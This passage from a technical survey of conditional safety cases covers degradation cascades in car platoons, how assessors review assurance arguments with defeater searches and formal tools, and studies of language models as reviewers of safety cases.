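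Their example has two transport robots in a factory. Each can map obstacles by combining a distance sensor, an obstacle detector and a map generator, and may use the other robot's services. The template computes the failure rate of the combination by adding the rates of its parts. If the three parts fail at most 1, 2 and 3 times per million hours, the combination fails at most 6 times per million hours.

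Mirzaei and colleagues assume for simplicity that the failures are independent. The sum is a safe upper limit even without this assumption, because shared causes can only make failures coincide, which leaves fewer separate ones. A greater concern is that the three rates may change in a new arrangement. The method assumes that the argument for a basic service remains valid when the system changes. But if robot 1 uses robot 2's distance sensor, the readings come from a different position and travel over a radio link. The sum omits the link's failures unless engineers include the link as a separate service.

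The paper counts 20 configurations, the number of ways to choose three services out of six. This count includes unworkable choices, such as two distance sensors and no map generator. If each of the three tasks has two candidates, only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations can work. Engineers could easily write eight safety cases beforehand, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that a system this small needs it. Larger systems could have thousands of configurations.

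Mirzaei and colleagues modelled the services, templates and modules in an engineering tool. They leave for future work both formal contracts for the modules and an automatic analysis of whether those contracts are compatible. Until that analysis exists, software can reassemble a diagram without establishing that the parts of the argument support each other.

Möhrle describes two versions of the idea. In a factory, an engineer approves the result, as with the AutoSafety tool, while in a platoon the trucks negotiate contracts and combine their safety cases without human involvement. The platoon version therefore needs much stronger evidence about the software that combines the safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies three practical obstacles for safety cases that change during operation: operational data can arrive faster than anyone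 can process them as evidence, updating the argument automatically takes a lot of computation, and there are no common standards for managing the changes.

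## What does the argument say when a demand stops being met?

When a partner stops meeting a demand, the monitor withdraws the guarantee that depended on it. This alone does not make anyone safer. A baler can tell the tractor to stop, and a stationary tractor in a field is usually harmless. But a car following another at 10 metres on a motorway cannot simply switch off the function that controls its speed, because a driver could not take over in time. At 100 km/h a car covers a 5-metre gap in 0.18 seconds, and Hasan, Al Ahad and colleagues point out in *A Fault-Tolerant Controller Manager for Platooning Simulation* that the vehicles would collide long before a backup driver could act.

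The car therefore has to keep driving in some reduced way, and its safety case has to cover that too. In *Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts*, Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser build such an argument around a degradation cascade, an ordered set of operating modes to which a system falls back as failures occur. Engineers write the requirements for a cascade in order, each applying if the one before it cannot be met. For example, a lane-keeping system has to hold the car within 0.5 metres of the middle of the lane. If it cannot detect the lane markings, it has to stay in line with the neighbouring vehicles and urgently ask the driver to take over.

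### From platoon to standstill

The platoon's cascade has these modes:

| Mode | What the car relies on | Gap | What ends the mode | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Radio from the leader and the car in front, own distance sensor | Over 20 m | Loss of the leader's signal only | Cooperative cruise control |
| | | | Loss of all radio contact | Adaptive cruise control |
| Cooperative cruise control | Radio from the car in front, own distance sensor | Over 30 m | Loss of radio contact | Adaptive cruise control |
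| Adaptive cruise control | Own distance sensor | Longer still | Failure of the distance sensor | Request for the driver to take over |
| Takeover request | The driver's response | | The driver responds | Manual driving |
| | | | The driver does not respond in time | Controlled stop |

If the car's own control system fails, for example because of a faulty actuator, the car goes straight from any automated mode to the controlled stop. Sljivo and colleagues label the modes with colours from green (fully functional and safe) to red (hazardous). Manual driving is yellow, the takeover request is orange, and the controlled stop is red because a car standing on a motorway is itself a hazard.

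The failures can arise in the car itself, in another car, or in the communication between them. In a ConSert, a failure in the car itself would make an item of runtime evidence false, and a failure in another car would mean a partner no longer met a demand. If the radio fails, the monitor counts the demand as unmet, like any other unknown value. A fault in another car is the hardest to handle, because the follower learns of it only if the other car notices and reports it.

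### What the argument has to show for each mode

The top goal of the argument pattern is that the cascade adequately deals with the causes of a hazard, here a rear-end collision. The argument then goes through the modes one at a time. For platoon mode and the loss of the leader's signal, the engineers have to support four claims:

1. Platoon mode is safe while nothing has failed. The contract for this claim assumes that the car recognises braking in front within 30 ms. It guarantees a gap of over 20 metres, which sudden braking never reduces below 2 metres.
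2. The car detects that it has lost the leader's signal, for example because no message has arrived within a time limit.
3. The trigger is adequate. The contract guarantees a switch to cooperative cruise control within 10 ms.
4. Cooperative cruise control is safe while the leader's signal is still missing.

These are weak contracts. A strong contract above them states the overall safety goal, which is a distance of more than 2 metres in every automated mode. It assumes that all cars can brake at 5 to 8 m/s².

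Even the claim about normal operation needs the certificate to include a speed limit or a gap that grows with speed. The published contracts, which are simplified examples, include neither. As in the SafeCOP platoon, the permitted range allows a follower to have much weaker brakes than the leader. For the most unequal pair, a 20-metre gap leaves at least 2 metres to spare only at speeds up to about 77 km/h.

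The pattern's diagram has no separate goal for detection. Sljivo and colleagues address detection during design, when engineers go through the possible failures and define a check for each. A reviewer who looked only at the diagram could accept a trigger without asking whether anything would activate it.

Whether a trigger is adequate can depend on the starting gap between cars. In *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance*, Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann simulated cars that widen their gaps after losing a set number of messages in a row. Reacting to a single lost message prevented collisions during hard braking when the cars started 5 metres apart, but led to collisions when they started 10 metres apart. Widening the gap had weakened the radio signal further, until the cars fell back to adaptive cruise control while still too close together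 for it.

The claim about the target mode is easy to get wrong, and one contract in the platoon study appears to get it wrong. It guarantees that if the distance sensor fails during cooperative cruise control, the car switches to adaptive cruise control. But adaptive cruise control depends on the same sensor, so the car would immediately have to move on to the takeover request. An engineer who wrote out the goal "adaptive cruise control is safe while the distance sensor is broken" would find no evidence for it.

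The takeover request is also doubtful, because the study assumes that drivers are not ready to react at short notice. If a driver needed 10 seconds to respond, a car at 25 m/s would travel 250 metres without measuring the distance in front. *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons* (Zarrouki, Klös and colleagues, 2019) builds on the same study but removes manual driving from the cascade. In its last mode, the car stops as far to the right as possible and warns other road users.

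### While the gap is opening

Software can change modes in 10 ms, but the cars need much longer to move apart. Zarrouki and colleagues calculate the necessary gap as

gap = *r* + *t* · *v*

where *r* is the distance that should remain at standstill, *t* is the reaction time and *v* is the speed. The formula assumes that the cars have similar speeds and brakes. The values that follow are illustrative. Let two cars travel at 25 m/s and let *r* be 2 metres. With radio contact, the follower reacts within 0.32 seconds and needs a gap of 10 metres. Without it, the follower has to wait until its sensor shows the car in front slowing down. If that raises the reaction time to 0.92 seconds, it needs 25 metres.

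When the follower loses radio contact, the gap therefore has to grow by 15 metres. If the follower drives 2 m/s slower than the car in front, this takes 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 seconds, or about 9.5 seconds including the time to slow down and speed up again at a gentle 1 m/s². Braking harder would open the gap sooner but endanger the car behind, and *Incentive-based Platoon Formation* (2024) notes that an abrupt fallback may reduce safety in dense formations.

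With one loss of contact per 100 hours, the proportion of operating time in this state is

7.5 s ÷ 360,000 s ≈ 0.002%

The consequences depend on what the car in front does during those seconds. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s² just as the radio fails. The follower starts braking 0.92 seconds later, when it is already 5.5 m/s (20 km/h) faster than the car in front. If it brakes equally hard, that speed difference stays the same, and it hits the car in front about 2.3 seconds after that car began braking. If the car in front brakes at only 2 m/s², the follower can avoid a collision by braking harder. The safety case therefore has to limit both the chance and the severity of hard braking in this interval.

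Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022) class motorway braking harder than about 5 m/s² as a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year. Their report, *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, was written for ENSEMBLE, a European project on platoons of trucks from different manufacturers. If such braking happens once in 2,000 hours of driving, it would coincide with an opening gap once in about 96 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 2,000 hours a year, would experience this about once in 48 years.

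That result assumes that radio failures and hard braking are independent, which they probably aren't. Dense traffic overloads the radio channel and causes sudden braking, which adds to the load because several vehicles broadcast warnings at once. If hard braking were 100 times as common whenever the radio failed, the fleet would have about two such events a year. An attacker could also time a radio failure to coincide with hard braking. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) studies cars whose communication an attacker has degraded, and finds little experimental evidence so far on how well sharing planned movements protects them.

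One loss per 100 hours may also be far too optimistic. The platoon study treats a radio link as either working or failed, whereas Hasan and colleagues rate its quality as good, fair or poor. In their simulation of dense traffic, cars at the rear of the platoon often changed modes as the leader's signal came and went. A car that had to open its gap once a minute would spend 12.5% of its time doing so.

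Sljivo and colleagues treat this interval as hazardous and require engineers to compare its frequency and duration with acceptable hazard rates. This conflicts with their strong contract, which guarantees a distance of more than 2 metres "always". If a crash is possible while the gap is widening, engineers can claim only that the distance falls below 2 metres at no more than a stated rate.

A ConSert has a similar problem. During the 7.5 seconds, the guarantee for platoon mode is false because the radio has failed, and the guarantee for adaptive cruise control should be false because the gap is too short. If the conditions for adaptive cruise control omit the gap, the monitor will report a safe mode as soon as the software has switched. The certificate should include the measured gap as runtime evidence and a separate, weaker guarantee for the transition.

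### Making the transition safer

A platoon can reduce the danger by changing how it brakes. Hasan and colleagues simulated emergency stops at 100 km/h from whatever modes the cars were in, with gaps shorter than researchers usually recommend. Cars collided in 44 of 65 runs with ordinary braking. In synchronised braking, the leader broadcasts a warning and waits for a set time so that all the cars can brake together. With this method, cars collided in only one run, in which a warning took 2.8 seconds to arrive and the cars were set to tolerate a long series of lost messages.

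Waiting lengthens the leader's stopping distance, and the leader still has to avoid whatever made it brake. It stopped in 60.8 metres with no wait and 74.7 metres with a half-second wait, so the synchronised stop would be the worse choice if an obstacle were 70 metres ahead. The simulated cars all had the same maximum braking rate of 8 m/s², so the results do not cover a platoon in which one car has much weaker brakes.

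Some transitions are simple enough for a proof. Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, consider small rail vehicles, called pods, in which a slow pod merges in front of a faster platoon. The merge can be safe only if

gap ≥ *d* + max(0, (*v*<sub>F</sub>² − *v*<sub>L</sub>²) / 2*a*)

Here *d* is the minimum distance, *v*<sub>F</sub> and *v*<sub>L</sub> are the speeds of the follower and the merging pod, and *a* is the maximum braking rate of both. If a pod merges at 5 m/s in front of one travelling at 15 m/s, and both can brake at 2.5 m/s², the gap must be at least 40 metres more than the minimum distance. Barkai and colleagues then show by induction that if the first follower stays safe and never rolls backwards, the pods behind it stay safe too.

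At equal speeds, the formula accepts any gap of at least *d*. This is correct only because both pods start braking at the same moment, and the induction assumes perfect communication along the platoon. The proof therefore covers a merge but not the 7.5 seconds after a radio failure, when the danger is that a pod brakes late.

Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, examine lost messages and sudden braking together. They calculate how close the vehicles come to each other and guarantee a limit on the numerical error, including between simulated moments. This guarantee covers only the accuracy of the calculation, so the platoon may still be unsafe. They also find that some platoons come closer to a collision than others, even though engineers have tuned all of them so that disturbances do not grow from car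 to car. Evidence of this kind of stability therefore cannot replace evidence about the smallest gap between vehicles.

*Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (2023) moves the check earlier. Each vehicle tests every planned step against the safety specifications before carrying it out, and a fallback controller takes over if the step doesn't comply. The protocol also covers communication failures. It aims to keep every vehicle within the specifications at all times, so that none has to recover from an unsafe gap.

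### More than one failure

The platoon study requires the safety case to cover every combination of platoon, surroundings and failure, but "neglecting multiple failures, at first". The cascade can still handle some second failures. If a car loses radio contact, reaches adaptive cruise control safely and loses its distance sensor an hour later, it requests a takeover. The restriction excludes cases such as these:

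- The distance sensor fails while the gap is still opening.
- One faulty power supply disables the radio and the distance sensor together.
- Two cars fail at the same time.
- A failure occurs and the check that should detect it is also broken.

One failure can also affect many cars. If interference cuts off a leader and six followers from one another, all six gaps have to grow by 15 metres, so the last car has to drop back 90 metres relative to the leader. To open every gap in 7.5 seconds, it would have to drive 12 m/s slower than the leader, or 47 km/h when the leader is doing 90. If it slows by only 2 m/s, the change takes 45 seconds. An argument about one follower would not cover this, and the study's state machine describes only one follower.

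Analysing every combination of failures is laborious, because five cars with six possible failures each have 30 single failures and 435 pairs. Zarrouki and colleagues avoid a separate analysis of each combination by adding a delay to the reaction time for every failure. If failures of the laser sensor, the wheel sensor and the radio link to the car in front added 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, a car at 25 m/s would need another 12.5 metres. Losing the laser sensor matters more when the radio has also failed, so the method uses a delay larger than the sum for that case.

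Zarrouki and colleagues wrote 11 contracts for their controller and tested it against them in simulation. They assume a fast, reliable fault detector, so the tests provide no evidence about detection. One contract guarantees that a car that loses both radio links "eventually" switches to adaptive cruise control. A car that switched a minute later would satisfy it, so this contract needs a time limit like the 10 ms in the original study.

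*Risk of Cascading Collisions in Network of Vehicles with Delayed Communication* (2023) analyses platoons of 20 vehicles and finds that the risk depends on where the failures are and which vehicles communicate with each other, as well as how many failures there are. When each vehicle communicates only with its neighbours, the risk rises as the failures become more spread out along the platoon.

Lost messages can also leave cars with different information about which mode the platoon is in. In an example from *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (2014), the second of three cars stops receiving messages from the third, treats itself as the last car, and carries on as before. The proposed protocol limits such disagreement to one round of messages, which takes at least 260 ms. At 25 m/s a car travels 6.5 metres in that time, so the safety case has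 to account for this delay in the gap between cars.

### From model cars to trucks

Sljivo and colleagues applied their method to a fleet of 1:8-scale model cars that navigate with cameras and ultrasonic sensors and communicate by Wi-Fi. They report that the experiments succeeded, but don't give the number of runs or any measured gaps. They checked the contracts' guarantees by simulation and left formal proof for later.

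Experiments with model cars can show that real software joins and leaves a platoon correctly and changes modes when somebody disconnects a sensor or the radio, but they are poor evidence about braking. If a model drives at an eighth of a real car's speed with an eighth of the gap, a radio delay uses up the same share of the gap as on the road. But the model needs to brake at only 1 m/s² to represent a car braking at 8 m/s², which puts little demand on its brakes and tyres. The experiments also cannot show how a loaded truck brakes on a wet road, or how often its radio fails in traffic.

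ENSEMBLE drove trucks on public roads in September 2021, but with much longer gaps. The partners had revised their plans after the first safety analyses. In the demonstrated version, the driver is responsible for driving and the gap is never shorter than 1.4 seconds, or 35 metres at 25 m/s. The function brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s² and warns the driver if the truck needs to brake harder. This largely avoids the dangerous transition, because the trucks never get as close as they would in a fully automated platoon. Pezzano and colleagues analysed 43 combinations of malfunction and driving situation, and the strictest integrity level they needed was ASIL B. Their analysis assumed trained, alert drivers, a demonstration of about three hours, and working emergency brakes.

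The project described a second version only on paper, in which the following trucks drive themselves with gaps as short as 0.3 seconds, or 7.5 metres at 25 m/s. The analysis of this version covered 208 combinations and produced 16 safety goals, ten of them at ASIL D. The radio link would also need ASIL D, and some functions might need redundant systems. A degradation cascade would matter most for this version because nobody in the following trucks could take over.

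More recent work also leaves fully automated platoons for later. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (2026) recommends keeping people in charge for now, introducing platoons one route at a time, and reducing human involvement as safety cases become stronger. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) leaves tasks for future research, including compensating for lost messages and statistically analyzing emergency braking that starts while the vehicles are accelerating.

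## How is such an argument reviewed, and what have assessors accepted?

Manufacturers review their own safety cases before an outside assessor decides whether to accept them, and the work is slow. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search that much material for the argument may comment mainly on how it is presented. The review matters even more for conditional guarantees, because no engineer checks the tractor and baler again when a farmer connects them.

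### What there is to check

A reviewer has to find out whether the argument is well formed, whether each conclusion follows from the claims below it, and whether the evidence is true and sufficient. An argument can pass one of these checks and fail another:

| Check | Example of a failure | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is well formed | A claim refers to a sensor module that nobody has written | The whole check, if the argument is machine-readable |
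| Each conclusion follows | "The drive shaft has stopped" supports "no part of the baler is moving" | The check itself, but only for claims that engineers have written in formal logic |
| The evidence is true and sufficient | The test report describes an older software version | Compare versions and dates and repeat calculations, but not judge whether the tests were good enough |

The GSN standard divides a review into four stages of increasing difficulty. Reviewers first identify the claims and evidence and how they connect. They then look for structural errors, such as circular arguments, and for incomplete or ambiguous wording. They ask whether the premises support the conclusion convincingly enough only in the last stage. This order is sensible because reviewers must understand an argument before they can criticise it, but reviewers who run out of time will skip the most important stage.

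### Reviewing a conditional guarantee

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a thorough review of one safety case, on which six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, built a model of the system, and split up to weigh the evidence and search for counterclaims.

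That case concerned an AI model, so the figure may not apply to farm machinery. If it did, reviewing the 55 tractors, implements and sensors in the earlier example would take about 18 person-years, and reviewing all 3,000 combinations would take 1,000.

For a conditional guarantee, the reviewer can work through these steps:

1. Trace the guarantee to its evidence, and check that the evidence concerns the hardware, software version and settings named in the certificate.
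2. Try to construct a situation in which every demand and every item of runtime evidence is true but the guarantee fails.
3. Look for missing demands. For everything that passes between the machines, including forces as well as messages, ask what happens if it is late, absent, wrong or too strong.
4. Compare the contexts. Every note that limits the argument has to appear in the certificate as a condition.
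5. Inspect the default guarantee, which has no conditions to protect it.

The second step is the most productive, and it takes imagination. Large square balers have a heavy flywheel that can keep turning after the tractor's power take-off has stopped. Suppose a baler guarantees that nobody can reach a moving part. It demands that the tractor stop the power take-off within two seconds of a request, and it unlocks its doors when the tractor reports that the shaft has stopped. The tractor stops the shaft in 1.5 seconds, the doors unlock, and the farmer opens one while the flywheel is still driving the machinery inside. The guarantee has failed even though every condition was met. The baler has to measure the speed of its own flywheel and use that as runtime evidence, because a stricter demand on the tractor would not help.

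If engineers have a formal model of the baler, software can search it for a situation in which the demands *P* and the runtime evidence *E* are true but the guarantee *G* is false (*P* ∧ *E* ∧ ¬*G*). If the search finds none, *G* follows from *P* and *E* in the model, but the search would not detect if the model had left out the flywheel.

Reviewers can easily neglect the default guarantee because it promises so little. It applies with any tractor, so the reviewer has to imagine the worst one, which responds late and reports the wrong speed. The baler's default rules out automated acceleration from a standstill, but the reviewer should ask whether the baler may still request more speed once the tractor is moving. If so, the default is safe only with a tractor that stays within the driver's speed limit, which the certificate does not require. A default that gives the driver full control of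 the tractor is much easier to defend.

### Searching for defeaters

People who have spent months building an argument tend to notice whatever confirms it. *Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) presents a method that tries to counter this through an active search for defeaters, which are doubts or counterarguments that would undermine part of the case if they were true. The standard of success is indefeasible justification, which *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) explains as confidence that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy the system.

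A defeater usually starts as a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here". Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, have developers attach it to the suspect part of the argument and later sharpen it into a specific counterclaim with its own supporting argument. The investigation can have three results:

- If the counterclaim is true, the defeater is sustained, and the developers have to change the argument and possibly the system.
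- If it is false, the defeater is refuted. It can stay in the case as a comment for the next person who has the same doubt.
- If the problem is real but insignificant, the developers can accept it explicitly as a residual risk.

An invented example is the claim that the baler's door sensor reports an open door within 100 milliseconds. The evidence is a laboratory test in which the sensor reported all 10,000 openings within 80 milliseconds. A reviewer who has worked on a farm is concerned about dirt and raises a specific defeater, "Packed straw can hold the sensor's plunger down while the door is open." The manufacturer opens the door 50 times after a day's baling, and the sensor misses two of the openings, so the defeater is sustained even though nothing was wrong with the laboratory test.

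The engineers add a magnetic sensor at the other edge of the door and treat the door as closed only if both sensors report it closed. They repeat the field test, and the baler detects every opening. The original defeater still describes a real weakness of the plunger, but it no longer defeats the claim, which now concerns both sensors together. To record this, the engineers can attach another defeater to the original one, stating that straw cannot make both sensors report a closed door. They can support it with the new test. The reviewer then asks whether lightning could damage both sensors while a door is open. The manufacturer judges this too unlikely to matter and records it as a residual risk.

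Software can work out how far each doubt spreads. In the tool for Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as true only if all the claims supporting it do, so one open defeater leaves everything above it unsupported:

| Stage | Status of the straw defeater | Door sensor claim | Claim that the baler is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer records the doubt | Not investigated | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Field test finds missed openings | Sustained | Unsupported | Unsupported |
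| Engineers add and test another sensor | Refuted | True | True, if its other supporting claims are |

The tool assumes that each step in the argument is sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues leave soundness to human judgement because it depends on what the claims mean. A case may therefore have no defeaters because it is excellent or because nobody looked for any. An assessor should ask for both the finished argument and the defeaters that developers refuted. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with its rationale, assumptions and severity. These records would help the assessor distinguish a serious search for defeaters from a long list of easily dismissed doubts.

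These rules don't handle a demand on an unknown tractor well. The tool treats a claim with nothing below it as unsupported, so the baler's case could never be complete before sale. If the engineers marked the demand as an assumption, the tool would treat it as true, and the baler's safety would appear unconditional. It is better to put the condition into the top claim: "The baler is safe with any tractor that prevents self-acceleration at a standstill with AgPL d."

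*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. In practice, this can cover only the defeaters that somebody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby also want evaluators to finish with a "sentencing statement" that describes their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. For a conditional certificate, that statement should name each guarantee the evaluators accept and its conditions.

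### Proof inside an assurance case

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) extends it so that engineers can write an assurance case and its supporting proofs in one document. Isabelle reports an error if a claim refers to evidence that does not exist. If somebody changes a definition, Isabelle automatically rechecks everything that depends on it.

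Their example is Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area. A visitor presents a card, and the system may also check a fingerprint. One of its six security requirements limits when the door may unlock. Nemouchi and colleagues modelled the system as a set of operations, such as reading the card or unlocking the door, and had Isabelle prove that each operation preserves certain basic properties. They then proved that whenever a visitor's entry unlocks the door, the following is true:

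(*T* ∧ *F*) ∨ *C*

Here *T* means that the card is valid, *F* that the fingerprint matches, and *C* that the card holds a valid authorisation certificate from an earlier check.

The assurance case needs three claims to connect this theorem to the real requirement: the model describes the real system correctly, the formula expresses what the English requirement means, and the model satisfies the formula. Isabelle proves only the third. Nemouchi and colleagues include the other two but do not develop arguments for them.

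A reviewer should check those two claims. The English requirement also allows the door to unlock for a guard with an administrator's card, but the theorem covers only the entry of ordinary users, so it does not prove the whole requirement. The model can also differ from the program that runs on the door. Nemouchi and colleagues report that other researchers found defects in Tokeneer's software by testing it outside its expected operating conditions.

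A proof could show that the baler's controller never requests movement while the door signal is "open". Engineers would still need evidence that the signal is correct, and the proof would not cover the straw. In an informal step, Isabelle checks only that the claims exist, so it would accept a step from "the baler is green" to "the baler is safe".

### Testing what claims mean

In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) try to automate part of the judgement about meaning without turning the whole case into mathematics. Engineers split each claim into an object, a property and an environment. One example claim is that the software of a small drone, the ArduCopter (object), is fit for purpose (property) in its intended environment (environment). A plugin then translates the case into a logic program, a set of facts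 and "if … then" rules that a computer can query.

The program checks six properties of the case:

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Does the top claim follow, with no unresolved defeaters? | Is the drone's software fit for purpose? |
| Correct use of templates | Does each reused piece of argument have everything it requires? | Does the case contain all the evidence that the template for static analysis (examining code without running it) requires? |
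| Consistency | Do any claims contradict each other? | "Has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | Does an object have all the properties that a claim about it needs? | Tests must cover the requirements, pass, and exercise enough of the code |
| Completeness | Do all objects of one type have a required property? | Every assessment of the drone must be finished |
| Compatible templates | Do any templates conflict when used together? | Templates for two different aviation software levels |

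If a check fails, the program reports the reason. In the ArduCopter example, the completeness check failed because the case did not show that the security assessment was finished.

This method could catch the partitioning error in the earlier avionics example, where evidence about partitions p and q was used to support a claim about applications in p, q and r. The engineers would record the partitions as the environment of each claim and add a rule that a supporting claim's environment must include the environment of the claim it supports. A similar rule could detect that a tractor's evidence covers slopes of only up to 10% when the baler needs 15%.

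However, someone has to write each rule. Murugesan and colleagues give the example of a father deciding whether his son's friend Tim is a safe enough driver to take the boy to a football game. The argument covers Tim's licence, accidents and reputation but leaves out the condition of his car. A father may well notice the omission, but a logic program would detect it only if an engineer had already written a rule about cars. The method is therefore most useful for checking the same kind of argument many times, and the farm-machinery industry could share one set of rules for all balers. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases, but do not measure how many errors the program finds or misses.

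### Language models as reviewers

Early research on language models mostly tested whether they understood assurance cases at all. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, asked OpenAI's model 22 questions about a notation for defeaters. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. Some questions required the model to invent a claim and a matching defeater, but none required it to find a defeater in a real case. The result is now mainly of historical interest. *CoDefeater* (2024) had language models look for defeaters in two case studies.

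Yu and colleagues tested complete reviews in November 2025. They used four published assurance cases, for a drug infusion pump, a messaging server, a lane-keeping system and the part of a self-driving car that predicts how other road users will move. Four models reviewed each case against each of the four stages in the GSN standard. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each combination, this gave 960 reviews. One researcher then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), following guidelines worked out with a colleague.

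The models did best with step-by-step instructions, and most of them improved a little more when the prompt also included an example of a human review. With both, the average ratings were:

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.33 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 2.83 | 3.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.50 | 2.48 | 3.61 |

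The reviews were well explained but only moderately useful for improving the case. Some comments were good, such as one from DeepSeek-R1 that two claims about the self-driving car relied on the same testing logs, which might not cover both the design and the operation of the system.

Other comments were wrong. The infusion pump's case mistakenly uses the label G3 for two goals, and Gemini reported that neither had any evidence, although one has plenty. Models also criticised supporting documents they had not received. When the four models graded the cases, their agreement was close to chance level (−0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement).

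All four language models sometimes overlooked undeveloped goals. This matters especially for conditional arguments, because those goals are where a baler's argument may depend on its partner. An ordinary program can list every undeveloped goal and every duplicate label, so it makes sense to leave such checks to ordinary software and use language models for the last stage, where the reviewer needs ideas about what could go wrong.

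These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the ratings are a poor guide to what a language model could do today. A more lasting limitation is that the study had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so the ratings measure the quality of what the models wrote, not how many faults they missed. To measure that, researchers could plant known faults in good safety cases, such as a missing demand or a mismatch between contexts. They would need to plant many, because even if a model found all 20 of 20 planted faults, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

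Recent research has also begun to automate the evaluation. In an earlier study, two safety experts reviewed machine-written defeaters by hand. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes an automated assessment instead and tests it on cases for adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. This saves time, but if the assessing model misses the same problems as the model that wrote the defeaters, nobody will notice them. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) adds that reviewers may find it hard to tell machine-written cases from human-written ones.

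Safety researchers disagree about how far to automate this work. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) investigated "whether there was any science behind the buzz" and, according to Yu and colleagues, concluded that a definitive answer needs more research. *Understanding* (2026) discusses whether automation improves or degrades the understanding that gives an assurance case its meaning. This matters in practice for systems that meet in the field, because the assessor is the last person to examine the baler's argument. An assessor who only approves a model's report may not understand the baler well enough to think of the flywheel.

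### Updating the case after a change

A review applies to one version of a product, so when the tractor's manufacturer updates the brake software, somebody has to decide which claims in the tractor's safety case are still supported. The baler's safety case needs no revision as long as the baler's demand on the tractor stays the same and the new software still meets it.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* automates part of this work for its nuclear inspection robot. The robot slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. Engineers write the required properties as formulas, and the program PRISM calculates whether a model of the robot satisfies them or how likely certain outcomes are. Whenever an engineer saves a changed formula, a plugin runs PRISM again and writes a new GSN argument with one goal for each property,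 supported by PRISM's result. Engineers still have to link the results of a second verification tool by hand.

The researchers have designed a procedure for changes after deployment but not yet built it. Each claim would carry an estimate of the effort needed to renew its evidence. After an update or a repeated alarm, engineers would classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They would then decide whether to renew the evidence for the doubtful ones by proof, simulation or manual review, starting with those that are easy to renew or critical to safety.

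Automatic regeneration keeps the argument in step with the formulas, but it cannot tell whether a formula is right. One of the robot's properties is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation "always triggers entry into Caution mode". The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

The formula means that, with probability 1, the robot will at some point be in caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored ten warnings and reacted to the eleventh would satisfy it, but a well-behaved robot that might complete its patrol without meeting such radiation would not. The plugin would copy this mismatch into every new version of the argument until someone compared the formula with the sentence.

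### What have assessors accepted?

Schneider and Trapp report that their approach has proved acceptable in industrial applications involving independent certification bodies. They give no details, so it is unclear what those bodies approved. An assessor might accept a ConSert as a convenient way to document conditions without agreeing that two machines may check those conditions by themselves. Conditional safety arguments in general are much better established, and three industries handle them differently.

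In agriculture, the AEF certificates for Tractor Implement Management cover only communication. For safety, a national authority approves the type of tractor under the EU's tractor regulation. The baler's manufacturer normally assesses its own machine and signs a declaration of conformity, under both the current machinery directive and the regulation that replaces it in January 2027. Nobody approves the particular combination of tractor and baler. Even so, this is the only one of the three schemes in which products from different companies check each other's certificates when they connect.

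Car makers often buy parts that suppliers developed without a particular car in mind. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes safety requirements and surroundings for the part, develops it to suit them, and passes the assumptions on to the customer. For example, a chip manufacturer may assume that the car has a separate circuit to monitor the chip's supply voltage. The customer's engineers have to check every assumption when they design the part into a car. If one is false, they can show that the difference does not matter, change the car's design, or have the supplier change the part.

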